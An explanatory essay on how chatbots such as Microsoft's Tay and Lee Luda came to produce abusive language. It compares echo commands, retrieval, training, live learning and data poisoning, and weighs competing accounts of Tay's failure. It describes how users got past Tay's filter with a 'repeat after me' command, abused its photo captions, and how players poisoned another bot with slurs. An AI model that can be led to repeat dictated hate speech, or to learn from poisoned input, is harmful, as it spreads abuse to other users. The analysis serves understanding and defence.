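# Chatbots that learned abusive behavior from their users, from Tay to Lee Luda

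## What were Tay and Lee Luda, and how can a chatbot pick up behavior from people?

Tay and Lee Luda were chatbots, programs that hold conversations in text, and both had the persona of a young woman making small talk. Their makers withdrew them within weeks of release because they produced hateful language. Both are now often cited as chatbots that people corrupted by talking to them. Whether that description fits depends on how they picked up the language, which can happen in several different ways.

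Microsoft released Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay had the persona of a 19-year-old American girl and was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft took it offline about sixteen hours later, after it had posted racist, anti-Semitic and homophobic tweets and attacks on individuals. The company apologized two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

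Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, released the chatbot Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old college student. It drew more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to *South Korea*, the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the privacy regulator's ruling on the case. Scatter Lab suspended the service on January 11, 2021, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, or on January 12, according to the interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0*. Critics objected to the chatbot's remarks about sexual minorities and disabled people, and to the company's use of private messages to build it.

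### Why developers want a chatbot to learn from users

Developers can pay people to chat with each other and train a chatbot on the conversations, but Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, point out that these conversations cost a lot to collect and often differ from what the chatbot meets after release. Users' own conversations are plentiful, cheap and on the right subjects. Hancock and colleagues expected that a chatbot in service could gather a hundred or more times as many examples as its original training set contained. Liu and Mazumder (2020), in *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems*, wanted chatbots to learn facts, expressions and conversational skills from users while talking to them, because systems built from hand-labeled data and hand-written rules often left users dissatisfied. The shortage of data is worse for small talk, because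 almost any message has many acceptable answers. Yoon (2023), in *이루다 Overview*, a set of university slides on Luda's design, lists insufficient conversation data as one of the field's three main difficulties.

Microsoft also had a commercial reason. A spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that the company would use what Tay learned to "inform future products", and Fortune (2016) quoted the launch pitch as "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

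Researchers have continued to train chatbots on user conversations since Tay. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training four language models on 14,000 logged conversations between ordinary users and two older OpenAI models, without ratings or labels. Scores rose on every test the researchers ran, including tests of instruction following and general knowledge, but none of the four tests they name measures abusive language, which is the obvious worry. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) warns developers against training a model to imitate users' poor behavior, and *BlenderBot 3* (2022), on a chatbot from Meta, divides users into "helpers" and "trolls".

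### How a person's words become a chatbot's words

Suppose a user, Ann, writes "People from Northtown are vermin" to a chatbot, and Ben, a stranger, chats with the same bot later. Whether the bot repeats Ann's sentence to Ben depends on how the developers built it.

A chatbot can repeat abuse most directly through an echo command, an instruction such as "repeat after me" that makes it output the user's own words. This requires no learning, only a rule in which a programmer specifies a pattern to match and a template for the answer. ALICE, a free chatbot with a public library of these rules, has one that matches "repeat this" followed by any text and returns that text. Russell Thomas, a doctoral candidate at George Mason University, described the rule in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016). When he typed "repeat after me" into the public version of ALICE,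 it returned only three dots. Thomas's claim that Tay used ALICE's rules or similar ones is an inference from the resemblance.

Ann gives the command and types her sentence, and the bot repeats it seconds later. In a private chat only Ann sees it, but on Twitter anyone can, including Ben, until somebody deletes the post. The chatbot has not changed, so if Ben asks it about Northtown that afternoon, Ann's sentence won't affect the answer.

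A retrieval chatbot answers by choosing a sentence from a response database, often one that a person wrote, instead of composing a new one. In Yoon's example, a user asks what to eat this evening. The program scores how similar that message is to stored messages: 0.9 for a question about what to have for dinner, 0.6 for "wow, I'm really hungry", and 0.01 for "did you sleep well?" It then outputs the reply stored with the highest-scoring message, a suggestion of black-bean noodles. Another method scores every stored reply directly by how well it would follow the user's message. In the later design that Yoon describes for Luda, the program first fetched plausible replies and then chose one based on the conversation so far. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) reports the regulator's findings that Luda's response database held about 100 million messages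 by women in their twenties and that the program selected one sentence from it as its answer.

A retrieval chatbot can repeat Ann's sentence even if she has never used the chatbot. She may have written the sentence to a boyfriend two years earlier, and a company that had obtained the conversation may have put the line in its database. When Ben asks about Northtown, he gets Ann's sentence word for word. Anyone else whose message matches it well can get it too, until the company deletes the line from the database. If the line includes the boyfriend's name, Ben sees that as well, unless the company has applied pseudonymization, which means replacing or removing identifying details so that nobody can tie a record to a person without additional information.

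Developers can also train a model on such conversations before release. A training log is a record of past human conversations that developers use to build or train a chatbot. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting what people in the log said next, or ranks those replies highly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Scatter Lab trained on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quotes Microsoft as saying that Tay's main source was anonymized public data, which its team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered."

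Ann's sentence is a tiny part of a log that size. If the chatbot composes its own answers, the sentence usually just makes some contemptuous remark about Northtown slightly more likely, probably in words Ann never wrote. Any user might get that remark from the first day on. The sentence's effect is also harder to remove, because there is no single line to delete, so the developers must retrain the model or block its output. Sometimes the chatbot does repeat the exact sentence. A model that has fitted its examples too closely, which engineers call overfitting, can reproduce them word for word. *TayAndYou*, a post on the site Smerity.com, offers this as the most charitable explanation for many of Tay's worst tweets.

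In a retrieval chatbot, training affects only which stored sentence it chooses. Luda had both a trained model and a database that supplied the words. Scatter Lab made the same distinction when it announced that it would discard both, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

Most people who retell the Tay story assume live learning, in which a chatbot changes during deployment based on the conversations it is having, so one user's words can reach another user. For example, Ann writes a sentence on Monday morning, the program absorbs it, and that afternoon it sends the sentence to Ben without any developer having looked at it. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described Tay roughly this way in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016),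 saying that it worked users' text into its replies and tweets. Hammond thought "learning" was too grand a word for recording and reassembling strings. *TayAndYou* raises the possibility that Tay did none of this.

When a bot learns live, how long it retains an abusive sentence depends on what it takes in afterwards. In Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Thomas quotes a web forum comment by an anonymous developer whose bot turned racist a day or two after activation. The logs pointed to one vitriolic user. The developer left the bot running, and some months later the racism was rarer but still surfaced occasionally. This is only an anecdote, but it describes the mechanism fairly well.

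A chatbot can store a conversation without learning from it. Tay could store a user's nickname, favorite food and ZIP code, and Microsoft could keep anonymized conversations for up to a year, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*. Ann's sentence could stay in such an archive for the whole year without changing any of the chatbot's answers to Ben.

Ann's sentence might still matter later through batch retraining, which means training a new version of a chatbot, at intervals, on conversations collected from an earlier version. The sentence then has no effect for weeks or months, but may eventually affect what every user of the new version reads. The delay gives developers time to filter the conversations, commonly for toxicity, meaning language likely to harm or distress a reader. Experiments usually measure toxicity by the score of an automatic classifier. Scatter Lab's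 chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, described a plan to retrain this way in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021). Kim denied that Luda was a repeat of Tay, saying that it did not immediately learn from its chats and that the company would use hostile messages as training material later.

Hancock and colleagues built a small system that works by batch retraining. After each user message, their program estimates how satisfied the user is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is above 0.5, the message becomes an example for the chatbot to imitate. If it is below 0.5, the chatbot asks what it should have said and stores the answer. Ann's sentence would become an example if she seemed to be enjoying herself, because the program doesn't check for decency. But the chatbot would not have repeated it verbatim to Ben, because during deployment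 it picked its replies from a fixed list of 127,712 sentences from earlier human conversations. Retraining could change which sentence it picked.

XiaoIce, the chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014, had no such fixed list. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that Microsoft had collected more than 30 billion message pairs from XiaoIce's chats with users by May 2018, and that 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations. Microsoft first filtered the pairs for inappropriate content and personal details. The paper doesn't specify whether the reused lines were originally written by users or by XiaoIce. Live learning was still rare enough in 2025 that *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), whose experiments used a fixed set of logged conversations, describes a continually updating chatbot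 as a future step.

If Ann writes her sentence to get it into the training data, that is data poisoning, which means deliberately putting harmful examples into the data a system learns from. Just telling a chatbot to repeat a sentence is not data poisoning, because nothing enters the training data.

Users can also change a chatbot's behavior without supplying any words. Their ratings and other reactions can serve as a feedback signal, which training uses to make some answers more likely than others. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a model to predict whether a reply would earn a "Love" reaction, then trained a chatbot toward replies with high predictions, alongside goals for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, "Love" reactions rose by 28%. A chatbot doesn't learn Ann's own sentence from this kind of signal. But if it produces a jibe about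 Northtown, and Ann and many others reward it, the next version may give Ben more such jibes until further training makes them less likely.

A chatbot can also pick up behavior from the text it reads while answering. Chatbots commonly take the recent conversation as input, so Ann's sentence can affect the next reply, for instance by leading the chatbot to agree with her. Only Ann sees that reply, and the effect normally ends with the conversation. XiaoIce's working memory, for example, was empty at the start of each session. A chatbot that looks up web pages or social media posts before it answers is more exposed, because Ann can influence it without ever talking to it. If she publishes her sentence online, the chatbot may repeat it or its gist to Ben for as long as it keeps finding her post.

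### Telling the routes apart

Each route leaves different evidence, and the competing accounts of Tay and Luda stand or fall by it.

| Route | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Echo command | The same words just above the output, in the same thread |
| Retrieval from a response database | An older text, written by a person, with the same wording |
| Training on logs before release | The behavior is there on the first day, usually without an exact match to any older text |
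| Live learning | A phrase absent at launch later reaches a different user unprompted |
| Batch retraining | A phrase or habit from users' chats is absent in the old version and appears in the new one |
| Feedback signal | Answers of a kind that users rewarded become more common after an update |
| Text read while answering | The answer changes when someone removes that text |

The echo test is easy to run if the whole thread survives. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, Davi Ottenheimer urged readers to ask for the thread behind every offensive tweet by Tay, because users who had dictated a line would post a screenshot of only the final step. A match with an older text is more ambiguous, because either a retrieval chatbot or an overfitted model could produce it, and an outsider may need the design documents to tell which one did. In both cases, the words were in the system before the current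 users arrived.

Live learning is the hardest to establish. An investigator has to know that the bot would not have produced the phrase at launch, that the second user's message did not invite it, and that no older source in the training data contained it. Older sources nearly always do contain common slurs and slogans. Timing alone is weak evidence. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in a day, and among that many, a nasty reply may first appear in the tenth hour only because no earlier message had prompted it.

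## What happened during Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter?

### What Microsoft said it had built

On launch day Microsoft described Tay as part machine learning and part script. The company's website for Tay, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), said the chatbot was built from mined public data and "editorial" by a staff that included improvisational comedians. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) noted that Microsoft didn't specify its AI techniques. Microsoft did say that Tay would record its conversations with users to tailor its speech to each of them, but left open whether one user's chats would also change how Tay spoke to others.

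Users could send Tay selfies for "fun but honest comments", ask it for jokes and horoscopes, or play Two Truths and a Lie with it. Neff and Nagy (2016) also write in *Talking to Bots* that Tay was built on XiaoIce's technology and, like XiaoIce, could search stored conversations and rank possible answers. If so, Tay was at least partly a retrieval chatbot.

Peter Lee, the corporate vice president in charge of Microsoft Research, wrote afterwards that the team had implemented "a lot of filtering" and run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). He said the team had also stress-tested Tay, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience." Lee gave no figures for any of this. A team could study at length whether people enjoy a chatbot without ever testing what hostile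 users can make it do.

Some independent evidence suggests that Tay had filters. Sources at Microsoft mentioned vulgarity filters to BuzzFeed News (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*), and Ars Technica found that Tay gave safe, canned answers on some subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. But Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, concluded that Microsoft had apparently not automatically filtered racist labels and common expletives. An exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced suggests how both could be true. When a user tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, Tay declined to comment on such issues, but it made the remark after the user typed "repeat after me". In that exchange, at least, the safeguard covered answers Tay generated itself but not those a user dictated.

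### From the first tweet to the shutdown

Tay posted its first tweet, a stretched-out "hello world", at 8:14 a.m. on Wednesday, March 23, according to *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. The entry gives no time zone, but Eastern time fits best because the entry also reports that Microsoft shut Tay down at about midnight, roughly sixteen hours later.

Around 2 p.m. Eastern, someone posted about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users enjoy provoking people. The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of chats with Tay. In Exploring Possibility Space, Russell Thomas puts the start of the first /pol/ thread at 11:00 a.m. The two times agree if Thomas meant Pacific time, which is how he labeled later updates to his post.

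For nearly six hours, people on /pol/ baited Tay more or less at random. Thomas read their threads and saw no sign that they knew how the program worked. At about 16:50, which would be 7:50 p.m. Eastern, a Twitter user discovered the echo command by accident. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on /pol/ with a demonstration. By this timeline, the command was publicly known for only the last four of Tay's sixteen hours, though someone may have found it earlier in a private chat on Kik or GroupMe and told nobody.

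Besides the echo command, people abused a feature that let Tay circle a face in a photograph and post a caption over it. BuzzFeed News shows users doing this with pictures of Hitler. Some nasty replies required no trick. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay on Wednesday about its failure to choose between two pop singers, it responded with a tweet accusing one of them of rape.

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy count about 93,000 at the end of April, perhaps because Microsoft had deleted some by then. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that the deletions took hours. The deleted tweets included a call for genocide. Another, which linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler, disappeared on Thursday morning while the Post's reporter was writing about it, so the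 deletions continued after Tay had gone offline.

Microsoft's staff also seem to have changed some of Tay's answers during the day. Users had worked hard to get Tay to endorse Gamergate, an online campaign that had harassed women in the video game industry. When one user asked about it, Tay replied "i think i do." Others who raised the subject got nearly identical replies, such as "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." The Washington Post took these as a sign that the editorial team had stepped in. Thomas took them as a fixed rule against trolling. Both could be right if somebody wrote the rule that afternoon. But the Post doesn't give the hour of either tweet, so the rule could have been there from the start and missed the question that Tay answered with "i think i do."

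Some of Tay's fans objected to the changes as censorship, while Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate, complained about the bot's abuse. Another user had prompted Tay to insult Quinn, who posted a screenshot with the comment "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me."

At about midnight Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx."

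### Three explanations in two days

By late Thursday morning, Microsoft had told reporters in a statement that Tay was a machine learning project. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate and indicative of the types ..." some people were having with it, the company wrote, adding that it was making adjustments. Readers would conclude from this that Tay had learned to be abusive from its live conversations with users.

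Microsoft gave reporters a different account the same day, one that did not mention learning. A spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that some users had worked together "to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and draw offensive replies from it. "Commenting skills" could mean the echo command, the captions on photographs, or Tay's general ability to reply.

Lee apologized on Friday, March 25, writing that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and that Microsoft, though prepared for many kinds of abuse, had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack." In computer security, a vulnerability is a particular flaw that someone can find and fix, but Lee didn't identify the flaw, as The Washington Post pointed out. The echo command is the obvious candidate, since people were sharing instructions for it, but none of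 the three statements mentions it.

The explanations can both be true, since a chatbot could have a flaw that lets hostile users feed it text and could then learn from that text. But the explanations suggest different repairs. Deleting one rule would have stopped most of the damage if people had merely dictated the tweets, whereas Microsoft would have had to change what Tay learned from and remove what it had already absorbed if it had learned to be abusive. Davi Ottenheimer of flyingpenguin maintained that nearly all the abusive tweets he checked were dictated.

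"Coordinated" also overstates how organized the 4chan users were. In Thomas's timeline, people tried things at random until one person found something that worked, and others copied it. BuzzFeed News describes a similar process, in which people noticed that Tay would repeat anything and joined in, and word spread to a second forum, 8chan. People shared a method, and many had the same aim, but neither account describes anyone planning the attack or assigning tasks.

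### The accidental return

Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, on the morning of March 30, Tay was tweeting again. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reports that it mostly repeated one line, "You are too fast, please take a rest," several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in fifteen minutes. Tay also tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, but it posted nothing racist.

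Microsoft told CNBC that it had put Tay online by mistake during testing. Thomas's blog speculated that someone had hacked the account, but the loop can be explained without a hacker. Meyer saw Tay replying to its own account as well as to several others, and the line reads like a stock answer for users who send messages too quickly. A program that sends such an answer to itself will trigger it again at once. Microsoft made the account private the same day and never reopened Tay to the public, though it released a successor, Zo, that December.

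### Should Microsoft have seen it coming?

Lee wrote that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." Critics agreed that Microsoft was responsible but argued that it could have foreseen the abuse, because people had manipulated chatbots and automated accounts in this way before. The Washington Post collected three examples in an article that NDTV republished.

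Anthony Garvan's 2014 game Bot or Not? matched players with a random conversation partner and asked them to guess whether it was a person or a program. The program reused phrases from its earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan tested it by typing "Hi!" and got a racial slur in reply. A handful of players had worked out how the program learned and flooded it with racist messages. This is a much clearer case of live learning than anything on record for Tay, because the slur reached a different person who had done nothing to invite it. Garvan removed the slurs and changed the game so that it mildly mocked anyone who tried to put them back.

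In Coca-Cola's 2015 #MakeItHappy campaign, the company's Twitter account automatically rearranged the text of unpleasant tweets people sent it into cheerful pictures and republished them, without learning from them. A staff member at the news site Gawker realized that the account would do this with any text, and got it to post a fourteen-word white nationalist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot that tweeted passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and tagged them for the campaign. Coca-Cola's account republished several before the company abandoned the campaign.

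The third example is Watson, IBM's question-answering system. Around 2011, an IBM researcher tried to teach it slang by giving it all of Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, much of it obscene. Watson couldn't tell polite language from profanity and used a swear word in answer to a researcher. The team removed the dictionary. Nobody had attacked Watson, so the episode is weak evidence that Microsoft should have expected an attack, though it shows how much filtering public text may need.

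The precedent that reflects worst on Microsoft is Coca-Cola, which had let strangers put words into its official account, and they had chosen Nazi propaganda. A year later, Neff and Nagy report, a Twitter user asked Tay to repeat the fourteen words of a white supremacist slogan, and Tay complied. Microsoft could have predicted that without any theory of machine learning. Walker (2016), writing in the magazine Reason, thought even the marketing invited trouble, since Microsoft had advertised Tay as having "zero chill."

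Azeem Azhar, a writer on AI whom Ingram quotes, listed some precautions: a blacklist of terms, a narrower range of replies, or people checking Tay's messages for the first few days, even if that slowed it down. Tay averaged 100 tweets a minute, so if a moderator needed five seconds for each tweet, nine people working at once could have kept up with the average rate. Busy periods would have required more people or a queue. Microsoft could have provided that many moderators, though it would have been a large staff for an experiment.

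In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue for human checking on more general grounds. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Developers can't know in advance how such software will behave, so they think developers should plan for surprises. The three had warned in 2008 that a developer's ignorance of what such a program would eventually do was no defense and was itself an ethical lapse. In 2011 they wrote that they preferred artificial agents that were "boringly predictable." The 2017 paper points out that if people had screened Tay's tweets before the public saw them, the public would have been spared the abuse and the attackers wouldn't have known whether they were succeeding.

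Another question is whether Microsoft took Tay down because of the tweets or because of the outcry, and the deletions offer some evidence. Know Your Meme, relying on another website, reports that Microsoft deleted racist tweets throughout the day, and the uniform Gamergate replies are dated March 23. If both are right, somebody at Microsoft knew that Tay was posting abuse and left it running for some time. Microsoft was therefore probably monitoring Tay's tweets, but only after they were public.

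Miller and colleagues argue that developers who release learning software to the public should control the environment in which it first learns, be open about what they don't know about it, and test it for longer and with more safeguards than ordinary software. They also want law and regulation to protect people who interact with it, with something like the review boards that approve university experiments on human subjects. They think such a board would probably have rejected Tay. As a safer way to study conversation, they recommend Candid, a social media platform whose learning software scored users' posts and held back the worst ones. The software published no posts of its own, so a mistake affected one user's post instead of producing abuse for everyone to read.

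Thomas was similarly harsh, but he started from almost the opposite premise and blamed poor software testing. He thought "repeat after me" was a fixed rule, probably left over from early development, when only engineers were talking to Tay, and that ordinary checks before release should have caught it. This undercuts Lee's claim of an oversight about one "specific attack", because a tester can notice that a chatbot repeats whatever it receives without imagining an attack. It also undercuts part of Miller and colleagues' case, because a fixed rule behaves predictably. Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code. BuzzFeed News calls the command a game, which would mean that Microsoft deliberately included it for users. In that case, testers may well have seen it and thought it harmless.

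*Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) was more sympathetic to developers in general, but found Tay's fate unsurprising to anyone who knew social media. Matt Scherer, who was working on an article about AI regulation, observed that the press had mostly blamed the trolls and let the designers off lightly, and he saw some reasons for leniency. Rules of politeness depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time, so nobody can write them all down for a program in advance. Restricting what a system learns may also keep it from learning useful things. A notice asking people not to send racist tweets would not have stopped those who wanted to.

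But Scherer thought that a rule placing most of the blame on users would work badly. It may be impossible to find out where a system learned something, or the behavior may come from thousands of small contributions, none of which seems to deserve punishment. Some people teach a system bad habits without meaning to, or without knowing that it is observing them. He therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to guard their systems against corruption. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* supports his point about the difficulty of tracing what a system learned. Even after a post-mortem of Tay, it finds a basic limit on how far anyone can interpret machine learning.

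These difficulties apply to abuse that a system has learned, but hardly to abuse that users dictated, because the thread shows who typed the sentence and when. The user plainly deserves blame for a dictated tweet. Microsoft does too, because it alone decided whether an account under its name would repeat strangers' words without anyone reviewing them, and I don't accept that the danger of doing so was hard to foresee. Microsoft has a better defense for the odd remarks that Tay made with little prompting, since no filter catches every offensive combination of harmless words. Its less troubled experience with XiaoIce may also have misled it about the risk.

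### How Twitter users saw Tay

Neff and Nagy studied how people on Twitter explained Tay's behavior. They collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, posted between March 23 and April 6, 2016, under hashtags such as #taytweets. They chose only tweets that commented on Tay's actions, features or personality. They read the tweets for recurring themes, grouped the tweets by wording and tone, and compared their separate impressions to look for blind spots.

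Users had two broad reactions to Tay. Some saw it as a victim, a naive program ruined by humanity, Twitter or the millennial generation. One asked why Microsoft should apologize when Tay had "held up a mirror" to what people find funny. Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to the murderous machines in the *Terminator* films, or suspected that it was studying human weaknesses to control people.

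Neff and Nagy don't say how many tweets fell into each group, so their study can't show which view was more common. They also didn't set out to discover why Tay became abusive. They describe Tay as having learned from users, but the tweets they studied show only what people believed about that.

Neff and Nagy were interested in agency, by which they mean roughly who or what was acting when Tay tweeted. People who pitied Tay attributed all the agency to its users, while people who feared it attributed a great deal to the machine. Neff and Nagy found neither explanation satisfying. They started from the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which a person gets something done through somebody else, and proposed "symbiotic agency" for cases where people act through a technology that in turn shapes what they can do. A user who dictated a slogan to Tay fits this description well,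 because the user supplied the words and Tay supplied a persona and a large audience that the user didn't have.

The idea is less helpful for deciding who is responsible for the result. Neff and Nagy do quote critics who held Microsoft at least partly responsible. Sinders wrote that if a bot "can be taught to be racist, that's a design flaw", and that releasing it on Twitter, which had a history of harassment, was a large oversight. The technology writer Chiel blamed the people on 4chan and 8chan who had shared the trick, but added that "this is on Microsoft too."

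## Did Tay learn its abuse from users, or only repeat it?

Sinders's complaint about a bot that "can be taught to be racist" assumes that users taught Tay something. This is the most common account of Tay's abuse, in which it learned the language from users after launch and then used it on other people. Davi Ottenheimer and Russell Thomas thought that users had mostly dictated the abuse. Stephen Merity, who wrote *TayAndYou*, thought Tay had absorbed it from old text before launch. All three accounts could be partly right, because different tweets can have different origins.

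### The case for live learning

The press mostly asserted that Tay learned from users as it talked with them, without showing an instance of it. BuzzFeed News wrote that the invective was "absorbed into Tay's AI as part of her learning process" until Tay produced it unaided. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay made racist and sexist remarks based on what it had learned. But the examples in BuzzFeed News show people using the echo command and the photo captions, where the user had supplied the words or the picture moments earlier.

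Reporters had some reason to believe in live learning, because Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter. BuzzFeed News quotes only part of a sentence from Microsoft researcher Kati London, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". Walker quotes more of it, including London's explanation that Tay gets smarter in "how she can speak to you in a way that's more appropriate." In its own description of Tay, reproduced in Ftrain's *Meet Tay*, Microsoft promised that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you." A chatbot can do that by remembering a user's nickname and favorite food, without repeating one user's words to another.

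Microsoft's statement of March 24, which linked Tay's inappropriate replies to its learning, is better evidence, but the company didn't repeat that explanation in its apology the next day. In the apology, as PCWorld reported, Peter Lee wrote that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people, but this remark is about AI in general and leaves open what Tay did. Kristian Hammond was more specific in MIT Technology Review, stating as fact, without a source or example, that Microsoft had designed Tay to work users' text into its tweets.

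The most detailed version of the live-learning account appears in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalog of attacks on AI systems kept by an American nonprofit research organization. The entry on Tay, numbered AML.CS0009 and titled "Tay Poisoning", has four steps:

1. Attackers reached Tay through Twitter messages.
2. Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data, which gave the attackers a feedback loop to exploit.
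3. The attackers used "repeat after me" to skew that data toward racist and offensive language.
4. Tay internalized the language and repeated it unprompted to "innocent users."

Only the last step would distinguish live learning from repeating what users dictated, and MITRE gives no tweet, time or user for it. The entry names Microsoft as the party that reported the incident and cites its apology, but the apology doesn't identify the flaw that the attackers exploited or describe a change to Tay's training data. The entry also cites an IEEE Spectrum article. What appears to be the same article, in the AI Incident Database, describes a plan for Tay to discover patterns of language in its conversations and imitate them later, but that plan isn't evidence that Tay learned abuse from users in sixteen hours. The remaining references are entries in two databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

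MITRE also equates repeating a sentence with training on it, but Microsoft has not disclosed whether Tay trained on its conversations during the day. Other catalogs have copied MITRE's account anyway. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, for example, reprints MITRE's steps word for word.

Later experiments show that chatbots can learn abuse from users. Anthony Garvan typed a greeting into his own game and got back a slur that other players had taught it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable exchange with Tay.

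### How much did users dictate?

Ottenheimer writes on flyingpenguin that he analyzed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets, which is more than anyone else who has written about the case, if his figure is right. He says the cause of the abuse was "almost always dictation." By his account, a user typed "repeat after me," Tay replied that it would do its best, and the user then sent something offensive, which Tay posted. Users didn't delete their side of the exchange, so anyone who opened the thread could see what had happened.

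This is good evidence that dictation was common, but not of how common it was. Ottenheimer doesn't report how many offensive tweets he found or how he decided what was offensive, and he describes the sample he posted as small and non-random. He writes in one place that "any objectionable statement" began with the command, and in another that this was almost always so. The difference matters because Tay tweeted so much. If, for example, 2,000 of its 96,000 tweets were offensive and users had dictated 95% of those, Tay would still have produced 100 offensive tweets in some other way.

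The Verge only partly supports Ottenheimer's conclusion, though he cites it as agreeing with him. Its article *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed. But it also says that some of the weirder ones had "come out unprompted", which Ottenheimer leaves out.

Thomas at first believed that users had dictated the abuse and that Tay had also learned it. In the original version of his post on Exploring Possibility Space, he wrote that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where the program could reuse and remix it. He added that Tay would reinforce words more as people used them with it more often. MITRE's account is similar, and PCWorld reported that "many believe" something like it.

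At 5:25 p.m. Pacific time the same day, Thomas added a note saying he now thought the passage was wrong. He had searched for later tweets in which Tay reused dictated text and found none. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated a sentence only right after the command, and people then spread screenshots of the result.

Thomas seems to be the only person who reported checking whether Tay reused dictated sentences, and he found no cases. That is some evidence that Tay didn't reuse them, but his search was brief, and Microsoft had been deleting the worst tweets from the account. He could also easily have missed sentences that Tay had reworded.

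Thomas also argued that several hours of random baiting by 4chan users, before anyone published the echo command, had not poisoned Tay. If Tay learned quickly from whatever people typed, those hours should have had some effect. But he gave only one exchange as an example and didn't compare Tay's early tweets with its later ones.

### Did the command come from ALICE?

Thomas thought the command was a hand-written rule, because obeying an order is "not chatty" and a program that had learned to make small talk would be unlikely to do it. A reader pointed out that chat-room bots had offered the same feature in the late 1990s. Thomas then found similar rules in ALICE's public library and concluded that Tay used that library or one like it.

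The details count against Thomas's claim that this was a smoking gun. The public copy of ALICE's rules that he describes on Exploring Possibility Space does contain a rule for "repeat after me", but the scripted response is a refusal, with an instruction to have a conversation and not play word games. Thomas guessed that the three dots he got from the live version were what remained of this refusal. So neither version would have repeated a slogan in response to the phrase that worked on Tay. If Tay's behavior came from ALICE, a Microsoft engineer would have had to replace the refusal with an echo or start from another version in which the phrase worked.

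ALICE's "repeat this" rule returns the rest of the same message, whereas Tay, according to Ottenheimer, acknowledged the command and then repeated the user's next message.

Microsoft could have written Tay's "repeat after me" command without ALICE. Its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had 230 special functions, or "skills", by 2018, and users could start many of them by typing a set phrase, such as "Start tongue twister" for a group game. Zhou and colleagues, who built XiaoIce, say engineers wrote the rules for most of these skills by hand. A "repeat after me" game would fit among them. So Thomas was probably right that somebody had written the command as a rule, but its connection to ALICE is a guess.

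Ottenheimer nonetheless presents the ALICE finding as "scientific proof" that the attackers had not compromised Tay's AI. Even if the finding were correct, it wouldn't prove this, because a program that repeats a sentence can also store it to learn from. After the retraction, Thomas kept a passage in his post suggesting that developers had used the command to seed Tay's language system and see what happened. The two men's conclusions are also not independent, because Thomas started from Ottenheimer's discovery and Ottenheimer then cited Thomas as confirmation.

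### The replies that nobody dictated

An advantage of Merity's account is that it can explain abuse that nobody dictated. He shows that one of Tay's witty replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. He expected most of the replies that attracted attention, whether clever or offensive, to be almost exact repeats of older ones, and he thought it "entirely possible" that Tay did no live learning.

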